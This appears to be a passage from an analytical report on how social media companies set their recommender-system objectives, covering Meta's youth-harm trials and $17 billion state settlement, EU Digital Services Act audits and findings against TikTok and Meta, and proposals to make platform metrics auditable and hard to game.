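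Other exhibits concerned what Meta knew about its youngest users. A 2015 document estimated that Instagram had over 4 million users under 13, the minimum age, including 30% of all 10- to 12-year-olds in the United States. In another, an employee wrote that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, also showed a "youth empathy" document that referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, such as disrupted sleep. These exhibits suggest that some staff knew more screen time could be bad for users, but they don't show what Meta was aiming for.

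### Meta's answer

In a deposition that New Mexico's lawyers recorded in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that he had initially set goals for employees to increase the time teenagers spent on the platform. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying that time was "one of the major engagement goals" but that "sometime during 2017 and beyond" Meta had turned to other metrics. In Los Angeles, he said he had decided that teams should not have specific goals around time and should focus on "utility and value instead".

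If Zuckerberg's account is right, the two older documents prove little about Meta's recent goals. The 2015 email predates the change he describes, and the 2017 goals date from the year he says it began. Only the 2022 documents can be used to test his account.

Zuckerberg testified that the milestones were not goals but "something we expect to see" if the company did good work. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. His "basic assumption" was that people use valuable things more. He said this was different from asking a team to get people to spend more time. He took Mosseri's stretch goal to mean that Meta was trying to make its services more valuable while measuring its progress against competitors.

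He also rejected the idea that Meta makes more money by maximising time. He said he didn't care about the next quarter or so, that people had to have a good experience if the platform was to last, and that teenagers brought in less than 1% of revenue. Mosseri had testified a week earlier that profiting at the expense of people's well-being was "not good for the company, over the long run". The revenue figure is weak evidence, because the document about tweens suggests that some staff valued children as future users, and a company that plans for the long run has more reason to recruit them early.

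Lanier compared this testimony with Zuckerberg's earlier statement to Congress, "I don't give our Instagram team goals" for raising the time people spend. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, report that the internal documents seemed to contradict that statement. It is in the present tense, so goals that Meta had already dropped would not make it false. Mosseri's stretch goal is harder to reconcile with the statement. The goal was personal, not a team's, so the statement could still be literally true, but Instagram's teams would presumably have noticed what their boss wanted.

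### When is a milestone a goal?

The milestones document alone can't settle whether its number was a forecast or a target, because the same number could be either. That depends on whether people at Meta only expected to reach the number or changed what they did because of it. The table compares what one would expect to find in each case with the evidence reported from the trials.

| Where to look | If it is a forecast | If it is a target | Evidence from the trials |
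|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Bonuses don't depend on it | Reaching it raises bonuses | Mosseri's review discusses time spent, but no link to pay is reported |
| Launch decisions | Meta accepts less time if users benefit | Meta refuses changes that reduce time | A former employee says it refused one |
| A missed number | Analysts correct the forecast | Managers tell teams to make up the shortfall | None reported |

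Executive pay would be the simplest evidence of Meta's goals. A performance review is a natural place to record achievements that affect an executive's bonus, so Mosseri's remarks suggest that time spent affected his. They don't show how much, since reviews also include results that have no effect on pay. The bonus formula would show whether Mosseri would have earned anything for passing TikTok on time spent.

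The evidence on **launch decisions** is stronger. It comes from George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023. The team wanted "take a break", a feature that prompts people to stop after they have scrolled for a while, to be on by default for younger teenagers. Few people switch on such a feature themselves. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his testimony that the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

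If Volichenko is right, these metrics were guardrails for a well-being feature about five years after Meta says it gave up time goals. Zuckerberg set a similar condition in 2020, when he would not launch a fix for false content if it reduced "meaningful social interaction" too much. Such guardrails are also hard to reconcile with the claim that time was only a proxy for value, since a reminder that helps people stop scrolling they don't value reduces their time without taking away anything they value.

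However, this is one person's account of one decision, and Volichenko left Meta because its values did not match his own. The reported testimony doesn't show how large the trade-off was or who refused. Meta made the feature the default for teenagers when it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024, so the refusal was not permanent. Mosseri objected that the states' lawyer was singling out one of many safety features.

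In another disputed decision, Zuckerberg lifted Instagram's temporary ban on filters that imitate the effects of plastic surgery, though Instagram would not recommend them. He said this was a matter of free expression and that he had seen no clear evidence of harm. An employee with two teenage daughters wrote to him, "I don't think it's the right call". No reported evidence shows that time spent on Instagram decided the matter. If the accounts of both decisions are accurate, a safety measure could fail either because it reduced usage or because its supporters could not prove the harm.

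The most informative evidence would be how Meta responded to a missed milestone. Suppose daily use had reached 41 minutes in 2024, when steady growth would have brought it to 42. The milestone was a forecast if analysts simply lowered their projection, but a target if managers asked every team for ideas to recover the missing minute, whatever the document called it. Zuckerberg's own explanation makes this test important. If managers expect good work to produce 46 minutes, they may take 44 as a sign that the work was not good enough, and their teams will have a reason to raise the number even though nobody has called it a goal.

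One test of the claim about value would be if use overshot to 50 minutes while people said in surveys that they were less satisfied. A company that cared about value would treat the extra minutes as a warning. Lanier raised this problem in court by asking whether people might also use something more because it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied. "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here." He may be right, but to show it he would need a measure of value other than time spent, such as surveys or experiments in which people stay off the app.

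### What lawyers leave out

Trial exhibits are a poor sample of what a company writes because lawyers choose them to support their case. If Meta had produced 10,000 planning documents and only 1% treated time spent as a goal, the plaintiffs' lawyers would still have 100 exhibits, and a jury that saw only those might conclude that the company cared about little else. Meta's lawyers also chose their exhibits, including a 2018 email in which Zuckerberg told Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that he wanted technology to improve people's well-being. Reporters then choose what to report from what both sides present.

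The lawyers' selection of documents matters less for some claims than for others. One authentic document is enough to disprove a claim that nobody at Instagram had a goal for time spent after 2017, and Mosseri's review comes close to doing so. But documents chosen by lawyers, however many there are, can't show how much weight Meta gave time spent compared with satisfaction, safety or revenue. To work that out, an auditor would need a complete set of launch decisions, including those in which Meta gave up time spent for something else.

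### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with Kaley before the trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would also appeal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The case was a bellwether, a test case whose result may guide thousands of similar lawsuits.

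Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so the jury did not have to decide what Instagram optimised. A company could be negligent if it sincerely aimed at value but ignored signs of harm, and one that openly maximised time spent could still win if the jury decided that something else had caused the harm. Meta and Google argued that Kaley's difficulties came largely from a troubled home life, and that years of medical records barely mentioned social media. The punitive damages imply something worse than carelessness, because California law allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud. But a company can knowingly disregard a danger to users without making time spent its goal.

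### The settlement with the states

The Oakland trial might have revealed more, but it began on 18 August and was expected to last about six weeks, and it never ran its full length. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta and the states settled on 26 August, a day after Mosseri began testifying and before Zuckerberg did. The jury therefore never ruled on the states' claim that Meta had deliberately designed addictive features.

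The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case on the day it was announced. Florida rejected it, and its attorney general said, "We'll see them at trial", according to Orlando Weekly.

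The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if other large social media companies accept similar protections for young users. The minimum averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the restrictions on its products may matter more to the company than the payments.

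California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours;
- no display of like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters;
- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

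If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will increase to nine hours. These terms restrict what Meta's products may do, but the summary lists no restriction on the metrics Meta may pursue, its team goals or its launch criteria.

A company can limit each person's use and still pursue the same target for average use. Suppose one teenager uses Instagram for 180 minutes a day and another for 30, an average of 105. The two-hour limit cuts the first to 120 minutes and the average to 75. A team that still wanted an average of 105 could get it by raising the second teenager's use to 90 minutes. The heavy user would be better protected, which may be what the states cared about most, but the lighter user would be worse off.

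The settlement appoints an independent auditor to oversee compliance. The auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", report regularly and be able to take concerns to the attorneys general. The auditor could probably find out how Meta uses its milestones, but the summary doesn't list this among the auditor's duties. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, but this ban might not cover statements about team goals.

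Checking compliance with the letter of the terms may not be enough. Jurors in Oakland saw an internal passage about how Meta responds to regulators: "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said he did not remember whether he wrote it.

Jury selection for another trial in Los Angeles began on 28 October, with Meta and, for the first time, Snap as defendants, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports that it is only the second case brought by individual plaintiffs to reach trial. Zuckerberg was again expected to testify, according to ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026). His testimony would give lawyers another chance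 to ask what happened at Meta when Instagram missed a milestone.

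## What do regulators require, and can a company pass without changing its goal?

Meta's American settlement limits how long teenagers can use its products but, going by the published summary, doesn't restrict the company's metrics. European regulators have tried to address metrics more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms explain their recommender systems, look for harm those systems may do, and pay an outside firm to check their compliance. The strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a company breaks them, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

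The duties now extend beyond feeds and conventional search engines. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), a blog post mainly about another case.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Five of the law's duties bear on what a recommender system aims at.

| Duty | Article | What the company has to do |
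|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 27 | Describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in plain language, and why some matter more than others |
| Alternative feed | 38 | Offer at least one version that is not based on profiling |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 34, 35 | Assess how its design may cause harm, and take effective measures against it |
| Independent audit | 37 | Hire an outside auditor to check its compliance |
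| Data access | 40 | Give qualified researchers data for studying these risks |

Companies must complete a risk assessment once a year and undergo an audit at least once a year, according to the European Ombudsman's summary of the rules. The law also requires them to appoint a compliance officer.

A company can meet the disclosure duty and still say little about its goal. Suppose it tells users that it ranks posts by predicted likes and comments, and that comments matter most because they show real interest. If an engineer then raises the weight of a comment from 4 times that of a like to 8 times, many posts change rank, but the description stays true without any edits.

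The alternative feed has a similar limit. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about an individual, such as her interests. A feed that shows everyone in a country the most popular videos does no profiling, but it may still select for whatever holds attention. Users also have to choose the alternative, and the company can keep optimising its main feed for the same goal.

Articles 34 and 35 go further because they concern effects. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a company must consider whether and how the design of its recommender system influences the risks it creates. Its remedies must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Even so, the company has to address whether its system does harm, which it could do well without saying which metric decides its launches.

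Data access could fill that gap. Vetted researchers can request non-public data, and records of A/B tests would tell them far more about launch criteria than any number of feeds. But access has been disputed. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access even to public data.

### What the first audits checked

Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares how the reports covered recommender systems. Chapman works at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which convened the group behind *Better Feeds*, and so has a stake in stronger rules, but the differences between the audits are clear from their wording.

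The law does not define several of its central terms, so companies and auditors supplied their own definitions. TikTok took "main parameters" to mean "broad categories of signals", Snap took them to be the primary factors that determine the output, and Google and X offered no definition. The law also requires a "directly and easily accessible" option for users to change their feed. For Snap this meant a tool available to all users, while for Pinterest it meant a pop-up that takes one click. A setting four menus deep would meet the first definition but not the second.

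The auditors also did different work. This is how Chapman describes their checks on the settings that let users change their recommendations:

| Platform | What the auditor did |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Looked at the description of the system and at sample changes |
| Pinterest | Read documents and code to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snap | Checked whether the company had tested and approved a sample of its systems under its own policies |
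| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| X | Could not carry out the planned tests for lack of resources |

Five passes on this duty would therefore mean different things. Chapman considers YouTube's audit the most robust because the auditor looked at what the system did. But even that test shows only that a setting works, not what the feed is optimised for when users leave the settings alone, as most presumably do.

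Chapman also found little sign that auditors had used the companies' own data, such as user surveys or the weights in the ranking formula. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory research project, notes that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems. This may be partly because audit firms developed their methods for accounts and IT controls, which stay fixed during an audit, whereas a recommender system changes with every launch and responds to each user.

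Results improved in the second year. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that has audited TikTok, counted auditors' opinions on individual duties.

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A negative opinion, or a positive one with comments, comes with recommendations and a timetable for carrying them out, as Google explains in its response to its audit. Companies had a year to act on the recommendations, so some of the improvement may be real. But the share of positive opinions would also rise if auditors became more lenient, adopted easier definitions, or lost clients to more lenient firms.

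X's change of auditor is a reason to take the last possibility seriously. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical and gave unfavourable opinions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) argues that X did this instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, and one case doesn't establish a pattern. Still, under this law the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and other audit firms can see that X replaced FTI after a critical audit.

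The companies' own risk assessments have a related weakness. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, published by a network of digital rights groups, says that the first round contained too little analysis of how recommendation algorithms shape risks. The second round left out baseline measurements and amplification rates, which show how much extra exposure an algorithm gives some content. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, conclude that outsiders could not judge from these reports whether any safeguard had worked.

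Companies published their latest assessments and audits towards the end of 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call such documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has put the documents in a public library that an AI assistant can search, with page references. Readers can now more easily compare how five companies define the same term, but the library doesn't include measurements that the companies didn't report.

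### The findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission can demand internal documents and run its own tests, so it does not have to rely on audits. In 2026 it used these powers against the two companies whose feeds had drawn the most criticism. Its findings are preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence and reply before it decides.

| Date | Company | Subject | Changes the Commission wants |
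|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender system |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented" |
| 6 November | TikTok | Repetition in the "For You" feed | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

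In February the European Commission objected to TikTok's design and to its failure to measure compulsive use. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists indicators that TikTok had disregarded, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also says users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. The German broadcaster DW reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every means available.

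The case against Meta was similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use of the apps at night and failed to consider how optimising formats such as Reels could lead to excessive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss the time limits that Meta switched on for them, and the parental controls worked only for parents with enough skill and time.

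These complaints concern oversight metrics, which, in the sense of the Reward Reports described earlier, are numbers that a company watches but doesn't optimise. A company could start tracking night-time use, write a better risk assessment and add a break that is harder to dismiss, and still judge its launches by time spent. The demand for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system goes further, but the press release doesn't say how anyone would measure Meta's compliance.

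### Why November's case was different

The November findings concern what the press calls rabbit holes, in which a feed shows someone more and more videos on one theme. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described the findings as the first time EU regulators, and as far as they knew any regulators, had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system.

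The February and July findings mentioned recommender systems alongside autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, but the November case was only about the recommender system. Officials said they were "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement.

The investigators also concentrated on videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as videos about what someone eats in a day. The alleged harm comes from seeing many of these videos, so moderators can't prevent it by deleting individual ones, and the Commission had to look at how the system selects them.

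Finally, the Commission said that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's request to see less of something, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Auditors could use the test accounts described earlier to compare the two signals. A regulator that asks a company to stop using viewing time as a signal is asking it to change its value model, not just to add another warning or timer.

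TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", said that they distort its platform's architecture, and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In its published reply, TikTok doesn't specify which statements about the architecture it considers wrong, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it denies that viewing time outweighs the button or only objects to how the Commission described it.

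The public cannot check the Commission's side either. Officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, and said they had not needed the exact algorithm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives no figures for how often the feed repeats a theme or how much the button reduces that repetition. TikTok will see the evidence, but the public may have to wait for a final decision.

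TikTok's own risk report gives the Commission's case some support. According to Isola, TikTok acknowledged in 2025 that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when the videos follow its rules. TikTok rated a broad category of such risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid showing similar videos in a row, but TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition these models allow.

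Part of the evidence for the lower rating concerned a different problem. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok leaves up, so the number of removals could double without changing how often someone sees a fifth sad video in a row. As evidence for its user controls, TikTok reported how many people used them, but not whether their feeds changed.

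TikTok may have been able to provide better evidence. Martin, citing Bloomberg, writes that an internal review found TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok could therefore have compared what users saw with and without the safeguards. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case shows how serious the ethical objection to holdout groups can be when the withheld change is a safety measure.

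### Would the changes alter TikTok's goal?

Suppose the Commission confirms its findings and TikTok removes viewing time from its ranking. The company could still launch any ranking change that raises time spent. Its engineers would look for other signals, such as likes, shares and repeat visits to an author, and keep the weights that did best in tests. The order of posts might hardly change if those signals rise and fall with viewing time, as comments and long views did in an earlier example.

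Real signals overlap less neatly, so the ban would probably have some effect. The effect might be large, because viewing time is the signal users give without deciding to. But the Commission also asked TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, and this may matter more if the tests measure repetition, because a company that swapped one signal for another without reducing repetition would fail them.

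The proposed KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, is worded more weakly. It would forbid platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, a provision that officials said the TikTok investigation had inspired. Read literally, it would allow a formula that takes 99% of its score from engagement and 1% from surveys. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a minimum share for other signals, but they would then have to define how to measure that share, because a term with a large weight can still have little influence on the score.

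Whether the DSA supports such specific demands is disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), written after the July findings against Meta, argues that a public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have foreseen how it would apply. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or the optimisation of engagement. The Commission could have published guidelines on these risks, as it did for the protection of minors, but had not. The article accepts that the harm is real and regards the findings mainly as the start of a negotiation.

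The objection is strongest against the demand to turn off autoplay by default, since nobody could have derived that demand from the law's text. It seems weaker against November's case. The law names recommender systems among the things a platform may have to adapt, and a company that identifies a risk in its own report can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. It could still claim that it had no way to know how much repetition was too much.

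Final decisions are probably some way off. In its case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's design in July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028, and any appeals would add more time. The companies may prefer to settle. TikTok ended the advertising part of the same investigation with binding commitments in December 2025, so a negotiated change to the feed is a realistic outcome.

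### Safety metrics in launch tests

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has proposed to intervene earlier, while a company is still testing a change. Under the proposal, from a 2025 consultation on additional safety measures, platforms would collect safety metrics whenever they test a new or existing recommender system on users. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, by Burnat and Davidson (2026) of the University of Bath, still cited this in May 2026 as a consultation proposal, which does not bind platforms.

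In the earlier test, a higher comment weight raised visits by 0.5% and reports by 3%. A company that looks only at visits may never notice the rise in reports. Under Ofcom's proposal, it would at least have to record a safety metric next to the commercial one, and a regulator could later ask why it launched the change. But unless someone makes the safety metric a guardrail metric by setting a limit on it, the company can record the rise in reports and launch anyway.

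Such records would still be useful when combined. In the earlier example of 300 launches, the average loss of satisfaction was too small for a single test to detect. If the company had recorded satisfaction in all 300 tests, an auditor could add up the results. With a standard error of 0.1% per test, the total loss of 4.8% would have a standard error of 0.1% × √300, or about 1.7%, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. To avoid the winner's curse, the auditor should ask for results from users whose data did not decide the launch.

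Ofcom already treats personalised recommendations as a main way children come across harmful content. In 2026 this led to a dispute with TikTok and YouTube over the safety of their feeds for children. Test records would give both sides firmer evidence, since a company that believes its feed is safe could show what children saw under the versions it rejected and the one it chose.

### Publishing weights and team metrics

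Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose more than the DSA requires. Under their Knight-Georgetown proposal, a platform would publish the input data its recommender systems use, the weights of the terms in its value model, and the metrics it uses to judge its product teams. It could group the weights by quartile instead of publishing exact numbers.

Quartiles are a compromise between explaining a system and giving away its formula, and they lose a good deal of information. Suppose X's ranking had only four terms, each in its own quartile: a like weighted at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 5 and a copied link at 20. If X cut the weight of a reply to 1.2, the reply would stay in the third quartile but be worth 2.4 likes instead of 10. That is below the threshold of 3 in the example at the start of this report, so post A would move above the more contentious post B.

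The bands would show coarser but important facts, such as whether a platform gives any weight to surveys and whether "not interested" is among the heaviest terms or the lightest. With that information, TikTok and the Commission could have had a narrower argument.

Disclosing team metrics would reveal a part of the company that neither published code nor the DSA's public reports describe. It might have settled the question of Instagram's milestones without a trial. But a list of metrics can mislead if it doesn't show what depends on each one. A team may report both satisfaction and visits every quarter while only visits affect its bonus. A useful disclosure would therefore list the metrics that count towards pay and promotion, and roughly how much each one counts.

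Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024 with duties set to begin in July 2025, requires platforms to explain how they assess content quality and how those assessments affect ranking. They must also disclose the results of large product experiments, which is an unusual requirement. A company's experiments and decisions can show what it was prepared to give up, which a description of what its ranking system computes would not.

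The law's constitutionality is unsettled, because the First Amendment protects companies as well as people from being forced to speak. American courts generally let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services if the burden is reasonable. They are more sceptical when a disclosure forces a company to take a position on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. By that reasoning, a numerical weight or an experimental result seems easier to defend as a plain fact than a platform's explanation of what it considers good content.

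Companies can also object that weights are trade secrets. A competitor could copy a formula that took years of testing, and authors could write posts to exploit it. X's decision to publish exact weights in August 2026 weakens the objection about copying, since a large platform evidently considered the risk acceptable. Exploitation is a more serious concern, as X's later measures against posts that beg for replies suggest. It is also a reason to disclose quartiles instead of exact weights, which would give spammers less to work with but also give honest readers less information. Neither objection applies much to team metrics, because an author who knows that a team's bonus depends on weekly visits can't do much with that information.

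### Can a company game a published metric?

Platforms can exploit published audit metrics, just as authors can exploit published weights. If a regulator says it will judge a feed by users' exposure to harmful content, as measured by a certain classifier, the platform has a reason to lower the measured exposure by whatever means are easiest. The Commission responds by keeping its tests secret. This makes the tests hard to game but leaves companies unsure what the law requires, which is the complaint against the July findings.

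Burnat and Davidson ask whether a regulator could publish its metric and still trust the result. They examine one way a platform could cheat. The same harmful message often exists in several versions, such as a video with two thumbnails or a post in two wordings, and a classifier may score them differently. The platform can improve its audit result by showing the version with the lower score, even though users see equally harmful content.

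In the main example, a platform can choose among four harmless items and three harmful messages, each in two versions. A score of 1 means the classifier gives an item a 100% probability of being harmful.

| Content | Original version | Altered version | Highest score in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Harmful message 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Harmful message 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
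| Harmless items | 0.05 to 0.14 | – | 0.05 to 0.14 |

The platform passes the audit if the average score of what it shows is at most 0.20. It can therefore pass by showing only the altered version of message 1, which is harmful but scores 0.15.

The repair is to group equivalent versions into a class and give each of them the highest score that any version in the class receives. Swapping versions then makes no difference. It also gives the regulator a guarantee. Let H be the share of harmful items in what the platform shows. Every harmful item now scores at least 0.85, and the other items can't score below zero, so

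0.85 × H ≤ average score ≤ 0.20

H ≤ 0.20/0.85 = 0.235

A platform that passes can't have shown more than 23.5% harmful content, whatever it was trying to maximise. The same calculation with the naive metric gives a bound of 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, because the lowest score of a harmful item is 0.10. A share can't exceed 1, so this bound places no limit on harmful content.

An auditor could also use the average score of each class instead of the highest. Swapping is equally pointless under this rule and the platform loses a little less, but the guarantee is weaker. Burnat and Davidson compared the three rules by calculating what a platform would show if it maximised its own gain within the limit.

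| Scoring rule | Guaranteed ceiling on harm | Harm the platform chooses | Platform's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version separately | 2.0 (no limit) | 100% | 0.820 |
| Class average | 0.421 | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| Class maximum | 0.235 | 7.4% | 0.672 |

The harm in the last row is well below the ceiling because harmless items also use up part of the allowance. The platform does best by mixing message 1, which scores 0.95, with the most profitable harmless item, which scores 0.14. If p is the share of message 1, the average score is 0.14 + 0.81p, which reaches 0.20 when p is 0.074.

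Burnat and Davidson also prove that the class maximum gives the lowest scores of any rule that treats all versions alike and never scores an item below what the classifier gave it. Any such rule must give the whole class one score, which has to be at least as high as that of its highest item. For a regulator, this means the repair is no stricter than it has to be, provided that a known high-risk version should never count for less.

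### What the guarantee depends on

The proofs hold for every strategy a platform might choose, but only under conditions that an auditor would have to establish first.

- **Every version in a class is equally harmful.** Auditors have to decide which versions are equivalent, and small differences can accumulate. If A resembles B and B resembles C, the method puts A and C in one class even if C is harmless.
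- **The labels are right.** A platform can concentrate on the few items that auditors got wrong, so a good average rate of agreement between human judges is not enough. If the chance of error is at most 5% for every single item, the expected ceiling rises from 0.235 to 0.285.
- **The classifier recognises at least one version of every harmful message.** If the highest score in one class is 0.05, the bound becomes 0.20/0.05 = 4, which is useless. Burnat and Davidson would report such a class separately as uncertified.
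- **The rules stay fixed.** The guarantee doesn't cover a platform that lobbies over the classes, invents new kinds of alteration or attacks the classifier.

Alongside the proofs, the researchers ran tests on 500 randomly generated catalogues. A platform under the naive metric always ended up with far more harmful content than one under the class maximum, on average 100% against 11.6%. But the researchers designed the catalogues so that each harmful message had a low-scoring version that was also slightly more profitable, and so that the classifier always recognised the original. The tests therefore show that the loophole is large when it exists, but not how often real platforms have one or whether any of them uses it.

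A slightly more realistic test used categories from HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. In that test, the class maximum reduced harmful exposure from 47.2% to 17.2%. The sentences and their grouping were real, but Burnat and Davidson set the scores and profits by rule. They suggest reanalysing a published audit with real data next, to measure how well classifiers cover the harmful classes and how often auditors mislabel items.

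The method would also need changes before it could help with rabbit holes. It adds up the harm of single items, whereas November's findings concern videos that are individually harmless. Suppose one feed shows each of 100 users 10% weight-loss videos, and another shows 10 users only weight-loss videos and the other 90 none. Average exposure is 10% in both, so any score calculated from it would be the same. A metric for rabbit holes would have to measure each user's exposure, for example by counting how many users see more than a certain number of similar videos in a day.

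The platform in these examples maximises its own gain under all three scoring rules, and the audit only limits how much harm it can do in the process. That limit may be all a regulator needs if the metric covers the harm that matters. But the class maximum reduces the platform's gain by 18%, so its engineers have an ongoing reason to look for harmful content that the classifier does not recognise.

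## Who inside a company should answer for the objective?

Engineers may change a feed every day, while a regulator may examine it once a year, so anyone who questions a change before users receive it will almost always work for the company. The table shows how the several groups that could do this job usually compare, though arrangements vary and few companies publish theirs.

| Group | What it knows best | Whom it reports to | Can it stop a launch? |
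|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The change and the reasons for it | Head of the product | Yes, by dropping the change |
| Experiment review board with members from several teams | How to read test results, and what other teams are launching | Senior engineering or data executives | Only if the company gives it that power |
| Integrity or model-behaviour team | Harms and odd behaviour that the main metrics miss | Varies, sometimes the head of the product | Seldom, since it usually advises |
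| Compliance function | Legal duties and risk assessments | Top management | It can warn management, which decides |
| Internal audit | Whether staff followed the company's own rules | The board's audit committee | No, it checks afterwards |
| Board of directors | What executives and auditors tell it | Shareholders | Yes, but it rarely hears about a single launch |

The groups near the top know the product well but depend on its success, and those near the bottom are more independent but know less. No group combines detailed knowledge, independence and the power to say no, so a company has to divide the job among several of them.

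### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide such work according to the "three lines of defence", a model that assigns responsibility for managing risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied it to companies that develop AI. The lines are:

- **First line:** the people who make the product and manage its risks. At an AI company, these are researchers, engineers and their managers, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
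- **Second line:** specialists who help the first line with risk and also challenge it, mainly the risk management team and the legal and compliance team.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. It is independent of management, to which the first two lines belong.

Nobody is sure where the model came from, but it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that large technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted it, although the technology companies did have internal auditors.

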